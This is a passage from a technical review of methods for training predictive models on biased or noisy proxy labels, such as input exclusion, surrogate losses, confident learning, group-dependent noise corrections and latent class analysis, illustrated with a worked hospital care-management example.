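The main assumption is ignorability, that past actions are independent of potential outcomes given X. It fails if a doctor acted on something unrecorded that also affects the patient's health. Gao and colleagues note that experts could have such information, but do not assume that they do, because that would violate ignorability. Madras and colleagues treat the same information as a reason to include a person in the system. Under ignorability, a person can still help by using the record in ways that a simple model can't. That advantage should shrink as models improve,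 and Gao and colleagues found that adding a person improved on the algorithm alone by less when the algorithm was more powerful.

The follow-up *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to several people with different strengths, to cases where past decision-makers always took the same action, and to new cases that differ from the old ones. None of these extensions addresses errors in the reward.

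### Experiments with human participants

The equivalence assumption is at least as common in experiments on how people use predictions. Guerdan and colleagues started from a review by Lai and others of more than a hundred studies from 2018 to 2021, removed studies of language tasks, and added papers from 2022 and recent preprints. Of the resulting 72 studies, 66 shared a set of simplifications that included treating the proxy as error-free.

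Probably more than 66 experiments took the proxy as the truth. Of the six exceptions, two studied unrecorded information in predicting house prices, two studied goals other than predictive accuracy in court decisions, one studied selection bias in hiring, and only one, on toxic comments, studied measurement error. No experiment manipulated the effect of decisions on outcomes or examined several sources of bias at once. The count stops at 2022, so we can't tell from it whether practice has changed since.

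In such an experiment, the doctor of the 100 distant patients would appear mistaken whenever they rightly rejected a model's prediction that matched the label. Researchers call people's unwillingness to follow good predictions "algorithm aversion". Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that separated it from justified doubt about what a model predicts.

### Leaving out inputs

A team that doubts its label but has no better one can still choose the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that including every available input can do harm when the label is a proxy. This contradicts the usual advice to include everything, which assumes that a useless input does no harm.

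Let W be a fact that the team could add to X. Write Ŷ_X for the best prediction of the proxy from X alone, Ŷ_XW for the best prediction from both, and δ for the difference Ŷ_XW − Ŷ_X, which is the adjustment made on account of W. Among people with the same X, these adjustments average zero. Expanding the squares gives the change in mean squared error against the target:

E[(Ŷ_XW − Y*)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y*)²] = E[δ²] − 2E[Cov(δ, Y* | X)].

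The first term on the right is never negative, so adding W makes predictions of the target worse unless, among people with the same X, the adjustments tend to rise and fall with the target by enough to outweigh that term.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for predictions that are linear in W. Here δ = c(W − E[W | X]), and c has the same sign as the correlation between W and the proxy, given X. If the correlation between W and the target, given X, has the opposite sign, the adjustments move predictions in the wrong direction, both terms add to the error, and the team should drop W. The researchers also show that if the proxy differs from the target only by noise independent of the inputs, the usual advice holds and more inputs help.

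Opposite signs are enough to justify dropping W, but they aren't necessary. In the linear case, the formula implies that including W does harm whenever its average conditional covariance with the target, divided by that with the proxy, is below one half. With the fixed error rates of the 1,000 patients, this ratio is 1/0.6, so dropping inputs would not help. The rule matters when W affects the proxy other than through the target.

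Policing is the paper's main example. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is therefore probably less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests would use the neighbourhood to raise their score when it should lower it.

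Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulate this with a linear model of neighbourhood, offending and arrests. With their settings, the two conditional correlations have opposite signs only if the overall correlation between neighbourhood and offending is below about 0.09. But by the ratio test, including neighbourhood makes predictions of offending worse whenever that correlation is below about 0.38. Between those two values, a team that checked only the signs would keep neighbourhood in the model even though it makes the predictions worse.

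They then used data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The data recorded later arrests but not later offences, so they simulated the offences under a range of assumptions. They compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used location. The smaller model predicted the simulated offences better if, among people with the same age and past arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again. The larger model did better if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend again. The real arrest data can't show which assumption is correct.

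Their other application used the synthetic version of the care-management data. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographics. For any number of places in the programme, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year, and more Black patients. The advantage could differ somewhat for true need, since the count of conditions also depends on access to care. A hospital that has this count for all its patients could train on it directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

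The rule is more useful to a team that can measure the target for only a small sample, or not at all. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using a small sample to choose inputs even if it is too small to train a model. A team with no such sample needs outside knowledge of how W relates to the target among people with the same X. The basic rule requires only the sign of that relationship, which is much less information than the label's error rates.

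### Rubric embeddings

The rule tests a feature that someone already suspects, which is impractical for text because essays and letters are often converted into embeddings, long lists of numbers with no individual meaning. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* instead includes only what experts consider relevant.

The data were 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the target Y*. To make a biased proxy, they drew a random number for each applicant, with mean b and standard deviation 1, and added it to men's scores and subtracted it from women's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. Because they had created the bias, they could measure error against both the proxy and the target.

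With admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures: 335 of academic record, 39 of recommendation letters, 14 of essays and 8 of work history. Language models scored every application on these. The main comparison was with a model trained on standard text embeddings, which reveal gender almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.6%) even though the inputs did not include it explicitly. Three others used:

- both the embeddings and the rubric measures
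- embeddings of applications from which a language model had removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender
- an average of the predictions for a male and a female version of each application.

The rubric model predicted the original scores most accurately, but the models with embeddings, alone or alongside the rubric, predicted the biased proxy more accurately. A team that chose by held-out error on the proxy would therefore have picked the wrong model. In the embedding model's top 20% of applicants, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5. The rubric model's top 20% had the best original scores and the most even balance of men and women at every level of bias.

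The alternatives failed for different reasons. After names and pronouns were removed, a model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 81.2%. Averaging the male and female versions of each application removed the direct effect of changing an applicant's apparent gender but selected fewer women than the rubric did. The embeddings missed some information about academic performance that was related to gender, so even with unbiased labels the embedding model favoured the female version of an application by 0.67 points. Averaging removed that advantage, although the original scores did not appear to be biased against men.

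The formula for δ explains the rubric's success. If the rubric contains everything about an applicant that matters to the target, adjustments based on the embeddings are uncorrelated with the target among applicants with the same rubric measures. The second term is then zero, and the first can only add error. The experiment favoured this condition, because the officers whose scores served as the truth also helped to write the rubric.

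A team that uses the method elsewhere has to know which facts bear on the target and be able to leave out those through which the bias enters. This is more than the sign that the feature-exclusion rule requires, though an expert may find it easier to supply. Even a perfect list of relevant facts doesn't make the label correct. If past officers marked women down, and women more often worked in public service, a model trained on those marks could still give public service too little weight.

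## How do methods correct labels whose error rates are known or estimated?

Leaving out inputs limits the damage from a bad label but doesn't correct it. A hospital that knows the false positive rate α and the false negative rate β of its cost label can work back from the label to the risk of a crisis. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in finding the rates and deciding which patients they apply to.

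### Four models of label error

An error model specifies what α and β depend on. Guerdan and colleagues describe four common error models in the appendix to *Ground(less) Truth*. The last column of this table assumes that α + β is below 1 for every patient.

| Error model | Error rates | Hospital example | What a model trained on the proxy still gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | α = β, the same for everyone | A clerk ticks the wrong box at random | The ranking of patients, and who is above 50% |
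| Class-conditional | α and β differ, but each is the same for everyone | Missed crises are more common than false alarms | The ranking of patients |
| Group-dependent | Separate α and β for each group | Costs miss more crises among Black patients | The ranking within each group |
| Feature-dependent | α and β vary with the record | Costs miss more crises the further away a patient lives | Nothing, in general |

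In the appendix, Guerdan and colleagues define uniform error as random noise added to the outcome, and say that the proxy then allows an unbiased estimate of the target. That can hold for a quantity such as blood pressure, but it needs correcting for yes-or-no labels. The equivalent error for those labels is to flip each one with the same probability, which pulls predicted risks towards 50%. If 20% of labels flip, risks of 60% and 10% become 56% and 26%.

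The appendix also gives the class-conditional assumption as Y ⊥ Y* | X, which would mean that the label is unrelated to the true outcome among patients with the same record. Guerdan and colleagues' paper on counterfactual prediction gives the correct condition, which is that the label does not depend on the record among patients with the same true outcome (and, in that paper, the same treatment).

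### Working back from the label rate

The label rate η, the share of patients with a positive label, is (1 − β)η* + α(1 − η*), which is the same as α + (1 − α − β)η*. Solving for the true risk gives

η* = (η − α) / (1 − α − β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the label rate of 46% among severe records becomes (0.46 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.3) = 60%, and the 16% among mild records becomes 0.06/0.6 = 10%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the formula also holds when α and β vary with the record, so a hospital could use different rates for each kind of patient if it knew them. If α + β = 1, the label rate is α whatever the true risk, so the true risk cannot be recovered from the labels.

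Small errors in the rates matter, and their effect depends on the patient's risk. If the hospital used 0.15 for α instead of 0.1, it would estimate the risks at 56% and 2%. If it used the correct α but 0.2 for β, it would estimate them at 51% and 9%. Estimates for low-risk patients depend mainly on α, because most of these patients' positive labels are false, while estimates for high-risk patients depend more on β.

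Dividing by 1 − α − β also magnifies sampling error. If 9% of a sample of mild records had high costs, the formula would return a risk of −2%. The problem is worse with realistic rates. When Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the synthetic care-management data with chronic conditions as the target, they put the cost label's α at 0.37 and its β at 0.38. The divisor is then 0.25, so the formula multiplies sampling error by four, and offsetting that would take about sixteen times as many patients.

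### Correcting the loss

Inverting a trained model's predictions works well for two groups of patients, but less well when the model has a fixed shape. If the true risk follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, the label rate rises only from 10% to 70%, and an ordinary logistic regression trained on the labels can't fit the label rate. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) avoid this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* by changing the loss so that training on the proxy fits the target directly.

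Write ℓ(p, y) for the loss from predicting p when the outcome is y, such as the squared error (p − y)². The aim is a surrogate loss, ℓ̃, which the hospital can compute from the proxy label and which on average equals the true loss. A patient who will have a crisis has a positive label with probability 1 − β, and one who won't has a positive label with probability α. So ℓ̃ must satisfy

(1 − β) ℓ̃(p, 1) + β ℓ̃(p, 0) = ℓ(p, 1)

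α ℓ̃(p, 1) + (1 − α) ℓ̃(p, 0) = ℓ(p, 0).

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

ℓ̃(p, 1) = [(1 − α) ℓ(p, 1) − β ℓ(p, 0)] / (1 − α − β)

ℓ̃(p, 0) = [(1 − β) ℓ(p, 0) − α ℓ(p, 1)] / (1 − α − β).

Because the average is right for patients with a crisis and for patients without one, it is right for any mixture of the two. For the severe records, the average losses are:

| Prediction | Squared error against cost label | Surrogate loss, from cost label | Squared error against crises |
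|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0.248 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 60% | 0.268 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

With the same labels, ordinary training would give 46%, while training on the surrogate loss gives 60%. The surrogate loss can also be used with held-out proxy labels to estimate how a finished model would score on true outcomes. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the accuracy of α and β.

The surrogate loss equals the loss on the true labels only on average. A prediction of 90% for a patient with a positive label gets a loss of −0.39, and with logarithmic loss the values have no lower limit. A flexible model trained on few patients can therefore reduce its average loss by memorising their labels. The sample-size term in Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee grows with 1/(1 − α − β), the same factor that magnifies sampling error in the inversion formula. Natarajan and colleagues also show that the surrogate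 stays convex, and so easy to minimise, for squared and logistic loss but not for the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

Their second method works with any of these losses, but only for classification, not for estimating risks. A true risk of 50% corresponds to a label rate of (1 − β + α)/2, which is 40% in the example. The hospital can either use 40% as its threshold or get the same effect in training by giving positive labels a weight of 0.6 and negative labels 0.4. It would then enrol all 400 patients with severe records, whereas the uncorrected model with a 50% threshold enrolled nobody.

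On synthetic data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods were more than 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted. Their theory assumes the error rates are known, but in their experiments they tuned the rates by cross-validation, and they say that users need not know them in practice. This advice is risky for a hospital that has only cost labels, because accuracy at predicting those labels is highest with no correction. Choosing the rates by that accuracy would therefore tend to remove the correction.

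### Rankings and thresholds

Fixed error rates leave the order of patients intact, so a hospital that only wants to fill 400 places needs no correction. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that this carries over to the AUC. If a is the share of positive labels that are wrong, and b the share of negative labels that are wrong, then

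AUC against labels = (1 − a − b) × AUC against outcomes + (a + b)/2.

Among the 1,000 patients, 70 of 280 positive labels and 90 of 720 negative labels are wrong, so a is 0.25 and b is 0.125. The cost model has an AUC of 0.79 against crises, but by the formula the hospital sees only 0.68, the AUC against the labels. The model with the best AUC against the labels also has the best AUC against crises, although the reported AUC is too low.

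Menon and colleagues prove the same for balanced error, the average of a classifier's false positive and false negative rates. The best threshold for balanced error is the overall rate of positive cases, and a label rate of 28% corresponds exactly to a true risk of 30%. They also show that balanced error is essentially the only such measure a developer can optimise without knowing anything about the label errors.

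For other thresholds, a true risk of t corresponds to a label rate of α + (1 − α − β)t. A hospital can rank patients without knowing either error rate, but to apply a 50% threshold it needs the difference between α and β, and if they are equal the threshold needs no correction. To estimate each patient's risk, it needs both rates.

These results no longer hold when error rates vary between records. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan consider labels that flip with the same probability in both directions, where that probability differs between patients but stays below one half. A patient's label rate is then above 50% exactly when their true risk is, but the same need not hold for other thresholds. Suppose one patient has a 40% risk and an error-free label, while another has a 30% risk and a label that flips 40% of the time. Their label rates are 40% and 46%. Both rates are below 50%, as the true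 risks are, but the second patient is wrongly ranked above the first.

The ranking can stay correct when error rates depend on the features, but the conditions are stricter. The error rates must depend on the record only through a score that orders patients by true risk. They must be highest near a risk of 50% and fall towards 0% and 100%, and β − α must not increase with risk. The 2016 paper suggests that this is reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. If the true risk is also a rising function of a weighted sum of the features, the existing Isotron algorithm can learn from the noisy labels without being given the error rates.

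The cost label probably doesn't meet these conditions. It misses crises among patients who live far away or have trouble getting care, and such patients can have any level of risk.

### Estimating the rates from the labels

Suppose that some patients are certain to avoid a crisis. Any positive labels among them are errors, so the proportion labeled positive is α. Among patients who are certain to have a crisis, the proportion is 1 − β. If the error rates are fixed, no group's proportion can be lower than α or higher than 1 − β. A developer who assumes that both kinds of patient exist can therefore train a model to predict the proxy, then estimate α as its lowest prediction and 1 − β as its highest. This assumption is called weak separability, and Menon and colleagues use it to estimate the error rates in their 2015 paper.

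*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses a closely related condition called mutual irreducibility, which means that neither the distribution of positive cases nor that of negative cases is a mixture containing the other. The paper shows that this condition holds exactly when the true risk ranges all the way from 0 to 1.

Correcting labels with known error rates does not require weak separability. Natarajan and colleagues say they assume nothing about the true risks, and contrast their approach with the 2013 paper, which treats the rates as unknown. *Ground(less) Truth* obscures this difference because one row of its classification lists the surrogate loss as the prediction method and weak separability as the assumption. A hospital that got its error rates by auditing patient files could use the surrogate loss even if no patient's outcome was certain. It would only have to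 assume that the rates were correct and applied to every patient.

Weak separability fails for the 1,000 patients, but the error rates estimated under it, 0.16 for α and 0.54 for β, are still useful as upper limits. If the error rates are fixed, these limits put the true risk between 36% and 100% for severe records and between 0% and 35% for mild ones. These ranges are enough to rank the groups but not to decide whether the risk for severe records is above 50%.

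Even when the assumption holds, the highest and lowest label rates are hard to estimate. Suppose the hospital also had 20 patients with end-stage heart failure who were practically certain to have a crisis. If 14 of them had high costs, the hospital would estimate β at 0.3, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. If it instead used the highest label rate among many small groups, it would tend to pick one that was high by chance and so underestimate β. Weak separability is one of several anchor assumptions, which use outside knowledge of the true risk at some point or on average.

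The task is easier when one kind of error is absent. In positive-and-unlabelled data, every positive label is correct, but the unlabelled cases include both positives and negatives. A diabetes diagnosis in a patient's file is usually right, while its absence may only mean that nobody ordered a test. In such data, α is zero and η = (1 − β)η*, so the hospital can rank patients by η and divide by 1 − β to get their risks. To estimate β, it needs only some patients who are certain to be positive. Menon and colleagues' 2015 paper treats this as a special case of class-conditional error, so β must be the same for everyone. This assumption is doubtful for diabetes, because people who rarely see a doctor are more likely to go undiagnosed.

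### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for individual labels that are likely to be wrong and uses them to estimate the rates. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start with a model trained on the noisy labels and use its predictions for cases outside its training data. The procedure then has four steps:

- For each class, average the predicted probability of that class among the cases labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
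- Assign each case to the class whose threshold its prediction reaches, or to the more probable class if it reaches both. Leave out cases that reach neither.
- Count the cases for each combination of given label and assigned class, and rescale the counts to match the number of cases with each label.
- Calculate the error rates from the counts, remove the cases whose label and assigned class differ, and train a new model on the rest.

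Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. Error rates must be class-conditional, and correct labels must be more common than wrong ones in a specified sense. The basic proof also requires the model to predict a label rate of 1 − β for every true positive and α for every true negative. Since the model's only input is the record, this is possible only if the record determines the outcome. A more general version of the proof allows errors in the predictions, as long as each prediction stays on the correct side of its threshold.

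This condition requires the record to determine the true class in every case, while weak separability requires this only in some cases. The condition is plausible for photographs, since a clear picture of a leopard is enough to identify it, but much less plausible for predicting next year's health crises.

The method can treat ordinary uncertainty about the future as label error, as it does with the 1,000 patients. The threshold is 0.36 for high cost and 0.75 for low cost, so the method assigns every severe record to the crisis class and every mild record to the no-crisis class. It estimates α at 0.16 and β at 0.54, as weak separability does. It flags 312 labels as errors, but only 126 of them are wrong, and it misses 34 other wrong labels. A model trained on the patients whose labels were not flagged would predict a crisis for everyone with a severe record and for nobody else. Even if the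 labels had been perfect, the method would have estimated α at 0.1 and β at 0.4.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method mainly on images. When they randomly flipped labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the method outperformed seven others. In ImageNet, a much larger collection, they estimated that 645 pictures labelled "projectile" actually showed missiles. Removing suspected errors from ImageNet moderately improved a model's accuracy.

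The ImageNet result concerns real labels, but it doesn't show that every flagged label was wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors that confident learning found in the original CIFAR-10 labels with those that people recognised, and the two sets did not align well. The paper advises caution in using estimated errors in place of human judgments. So the method can do well on errors that researchers have added at random, while its estimates of the original errors still differ from people's judgments.

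### Error rates that differ between groups

Suppose that the hospital serves two districts. In both, α is 0.1, but β is 0.6 in the first and 0.3 in the second, because patients in the first district find it harder to reach care. A patient in the first district with a 60% risk of a crisis has a label rate of

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 28%.

A patient in the second district with a 35% risk has a label rate of

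0.7 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 31%.

The less sick patient ranks higher. Applying one correction to everybody can't fix this, because it adjusts both patients' risks by the same formula and keeps their order. With the second district's rates, their estimated risks would be 30% and 35%. Using each district's own rates recovers the true risks of 60% and 35%.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) applies the surrogate loss with separate error rates for each group. It estimates these rates by confident learning within each group, so the 2023 classification lists "confident learning assumptions" for the method. The surrogate loss wouldn't need those assumptions if the rates were known.

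Wang and colleagues also adapt a second loss, peer loss. For each case, it takes the ordinary loss and subtracts a multiple of the loss on a mismatched pair, which combines one random person's record with another's label. The subtraction removes the advantage a model would gain by guessing the more common label. Label errors then multiply the average loss by 1 − α − β, so the method divides each group's loss by this factor. It therefore needs only the sum of the two error rates in each group and the multiple, which Wang and colleagues tuned on held-out data.

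They start by showing that a fairness constraint can do harm when it relies on the recorded labels. In census data on who earns over $50,000, they flipped 30% of women's labels and left men's alone. They then required the model to have the same true positive rate for both sexes, measured against those labels. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels were correct, and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women.

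To avoid this, Wang and colleagues correct the constraints as well as the loss. They calculate the true positive rate in a group as (1 − β)T + βF, where T and F are the shares of positively and negatively labelled people whom the model selects. This formula assumes that, among people with the same label, the model's selections are unrelated to the true outcome. The assumption fails because the model selects people by their records, which are related to the outcome. Among the 1,000 patients, a model that selects every patient with a severe record selects 80% of those who will have a crisis, while the formula gives 55%. The surrogate loss does not depend on this formula, and neither does the broader warning that, when error rates differ between groups, a model that looks fair on the labels is generally unfair on the true outcomes. However, the paper's theorem about the exact size of that unfairness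 does depend on it.

Wang and colleagues added errors to the training data at different rates for each group and measured the results against uncorrupted test labels, so the experiments don't depend on the formula being right. The table shows the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, followed by accuracy, both in percent. The corrected models use estimated error rates.

| Dataset and number of groups | No correction | Surrogate loss | Peer loss |
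|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 | 8.4 / 76.1 | 1.4 / 76.0 | 1.7 / 75.1 |
| Re-arrest, 2 | 3.0 / 60.7 | 0.4 / 62.3 | 1.1 / 65.3 |
| Re-arrest, 4 | 12.9 / 53.7 | 2.5 / 58.8 | 1.4 / 57.6 |
| Violent re-arrest, 4 | 7.2 / 52.2 | 7.8 / 55.4 | 0.7 / 52.7 |
| German credit, 2 | 2.7 / 70.5 | 11.1 / 71.5 | 1.6 / 70.5 |
| Law school, 2 | 2.7 / 90.2 | 2.0 / 89.9 | 0.6 / 90.3 |

Peer loss reduced the gap in all six cases, and the surrogate loss did so in four. Wang and colleagues attribute the surrogate loss's failure on German credit to the dataset's small size (1,000 applicants). The error rates they chose for men, α = 0.35 and β = 0.55, probably made the failure worse, because the surrogate loss divides by 1 − α − β, which is 0.1.

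A small gap isn't always a sign of success. With the true error rates, peer loss had no gap on German credit and an accuracy of 70.0%. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everybody would get the same result.

The most useful test for a hospital is the one in which Wang and colleagues added no errors to the labels. On the original census data, the surrogate loss reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and increased the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Peer loss reduced accuracy less, to 81.2%, but increased the gap to 3.8 points. Confident learning had presumably found errors that weren't there, as it would among the 1,000 patients. On the original re-arrest data, both corrections narrowed the gap and slightly reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the re-arrest labels may contain more human bias, but they had only those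 labels to test against. They warn that correcting accurate labels could increase inequality.

### Writing the errors into the model

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets developers state their assumptions about label errors as a short program in ProbLog, a language for probabilistic rules. In one example, an applicant gets a loan if they can repay it and no bias intervenes, and bias intervenes for 10% of people in poor neighbourhoods. A rule can apply to one group or to everyone, and developers can combine it with others, such as a rule for random clerical mistakes.

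A neural network predicts the true outcome, and a program uses the error rates for the person's group to convert this prediction into a probability for the recorded label. Training compares this probability with the recorded label and adjusts the network. With the error rates from the 1,000 patients, a prediction of 60% for severe records becomes 46%, which matches the labels, so training does not push the network's own prediction towards 46%. After training, the developer removes the program and uses the network alone.

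Here the program is the measurement model and the network is the prediction model, so anyone can read the developers' assumptions. The method avoids the surrogate loss's negative values because it never divides by 1 − α − β. In Adriaensen and colleagues' tests, the method improved both fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels. By default, though, their programs include the assumption that the true outcome is unrelated to the sensitive attribute. A hospital would have to drop that assumption if medical need differed between groups.

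Adriaensen and colleagues take the error rates from domain knowledge or from a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased labels. They rule out learning the rates together with the network because the recorded labels can't determine both.

To get a set of cases with both labels, the hospital would have to read patient files to establish who really had a crisis. An audit of 100 patients would include about 30 crises, enough to estimate β to within about 16 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take more than 1,000 patients, enough that the hospital could instead train a simple model on the audited outcomes. If the error rates differ between groups, the hospital needs an audit of this size for each group.

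## Can several imperfect measurements replace a true label?

Auditing patient files is expensive, but a hospital may already have several signs that a patient had a health crisis, such as high costs, an emergency department visit, or a questionnaire in which the patient reported feeling very ill. Each sign is sometimes wrong. If the signs are wrong about different patients, the hospital can work out how often each one is wrong from how often they agree, without knowing who had a crisis.

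### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis models several proxies as measurements of a hidden category, here crisis or no crisis. It assumes that the proxies are independent given Y*. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that, for tests on cattle, this means that once we know whether an animal has the disease, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another.

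Write π for the share of patients who will have a crisis, and number the error rates by proxy. The probability that three proxies are all positive is then

π(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃) + (1 − π)α₁α₂α₃.

Three yes-or-no proxies can produce eight patterns. Their shares add up to 1, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: π, three false positive rates and three false negative rates.

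Suppose that among the 1,000 patients each of the three signs has an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.3, though the hospital doesn't know this. The expected results are:

| Positive signs | Patients | Patients with a crisis | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 104 | 103 | 99% |
| 2 | 151 | 132 | 88% |
| 1 | 227 | 57 | 25% |
| 0 | 518 | 8 | 2% |

The hospital sees only which signs each patient has. Each sign is positive for 28% of patients, so two unrelated signs would both be positive for 7.8%. In fact, any two are both positive for 15.4%. If the signs are independent given Y*, they can agree this often only because both are related to crises, and the excess must equal

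π(1 − π)(1 − α₁ − β₁)(1 − α₂ − β₂) = 0.21 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0756.

The three pairs give three equations like this one. The share of patients with each sign gives three more, and the share with all three signs gives the seventh. Solving them recovers the 30% crisis rate and all six error rates. The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 70% of patients have a crisis and the signs are usually wrong. Researchers rule it out by assuming that α + β is below 1.

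The last column of the table is the constructed target, Ŷ*.

### Adding a prediction model

Researchers often get predictions in three steps. They fit the latent class model to the proxies, assign each patient to the more probable class, and relate the assigned class to the covariates, usually by logistic regression. In the example, the second step assigns everyone with at least two positive signs to the crisis class.

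The assigned class is an imperfect label, with an α of 0.028 and a β of 0.216. A model trained on it would predict a risk of 48% for severe records, but the true risk is 60%. Vermunt (2010), in *Latent Class Modeling with Covariates*, notes that the uncorrected procedure underestimates how strongly covariates are related to class membership, and presents two improved versions. The first step gives the error rates of the assigned class, so the third step can apply the same correction as for any label with known error rates: (0.482 − 0.028)/0.756 = 60%.

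*StepMix* (2023), a Python package, includes two such corrections. According to *A nested expectation-maximization algorithm for latent class models with covariates* (2017), the original correction handles only categorical covariates, while a more general one also handles continuous covariates such as age. The prediction model can be a decision tree instead of a regression, as in *An integration of decision trees into latent class modeling with covariates* (2026), which uses a two-step procedure that skips assigning patients to classes. Both procedures fit the measurement model first, so the covariates can't change what the classes mean.

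For this method, Guerdan and colleagues list only one assumption, that the proxies are independent. The third step also assumes that the covariates don't affect the proxies within a class, which *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) states explicitly. For the hospital, each sign's error rates must be the same for every kind of record, so the standard procedure can't correct a cost label that misses more crises among patients who live far away.

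### Two tests in two populations

With only two signs, the hospital would have three free shares and five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed solving this problem for diagnostic tests by adding a second population. Two tests then give three free shares in each population, or six in total, and there are six unknowns: two false positive rates, two false negative rates, and the prevalence in each population.

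*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions. Prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must be independent given the true disease status. The hospital could treat patients with severe and mild records as its two populations:

| Result | Severe record | Mild record |
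|---|---|---|
| High cost and positive questionnaire | 29.8% | 5.8% |
| High cost only | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Positive questionnaire only | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Neither | 37.8% | 73.8% |

These figures are consistent with crisis rates of 60% and 10%, an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.3 for both signs. If the two groups had the same crisis rate, the columns would be identical and the second would add no information. The method would give wrong answers if patients with severe records had large bills for routine care, because the cost label would then have a higher α in that group.

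Hui and Walter's method does not include a prediction model. In this example, the two prevalences are the risks the hospital wants only because there are just two kinds of record. With more detailed records, the hospital could use the estimated error rates in the surrogate loss and train a model on the cost label. The method would then replace an audit.

Replacing a true label with several imperfect measurements takes far more data than an audit does. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a test for bovine tuberculosis, estimates that it would take 50,000 samples to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, or 1 − β. The hospital might need fewer samples, because the number depends on how common the condition is. It could reach similar precision by auditing a little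 over 1,000 patients.

### When proxies share their errors

Costs and emergency visits both miss patients who never reach the hospital. Suppose this applies to 75 of the 300 patients who have a crisis. Only 10% of them have high costs and only 10% have an emergency visit, the same rates as among patients without a crisis. Among the other 225, each sign is positive for 90%. Each sign therefore still detects 70% of crises overall. The questionnaire reaches everyone and has the same error rates as before. Latent class analysis would give these estimates:

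| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a crisis | 30% | 22.5% |
| Crises detected by cost | 70% | 90% |
| Crises detected by emergency visits | 70% | 90% |
| Crises detected by the questionnaire | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate of cost and of emergency visits | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate of the questionnaire | 10% | 16% |

The model fits the data perfectly, but its hidden class is now "had a crisis and reached the hospital". It counts the 75 patients who had a crisis but did not reach the hospital as having no crisis, so the questionnaire seems to produce more false alarms than it does. The two signs with a common weakness appear more accurate than they are, and the independent sign appears less accurate. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise without correcting the errors.

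Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found the same pattern in simulations of four tests, two of which shared errors among diseased people. They fitted a model that assumed independence to about half a million datasets, covering 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and dependence. The median overestimate of the two tests' sensitivity was 9.4 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true value only about 18% of the time overall, and about 5% of the time in the largest samples (5,000 people).

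Four tests give 15 free shares for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can be detected. Depending on the method, overall checks of fit detected a problem in 65% to 74% of datasets, but its source was much harder to find. A common check, which compares the observed and predicted correlation for each pair of tests, flagged the right pair in 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 65%. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain that the model tends to fit the pair that agrees most often, usually the pair with shared errors, so the misfit appears elsewhere.

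Comparing one proxy directly with another has the same weakness. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of comparing a test whose true sensitivity is 80% with an imperfect reference test. The estimated sensitivity is the correct 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease. A hospital that validated its cost label against emergency visits could be misled in the same way.

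Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates from latent class analysis, but that the analysis was still better than treating an imperfect test as the truth.

### Ways to handle shared errors

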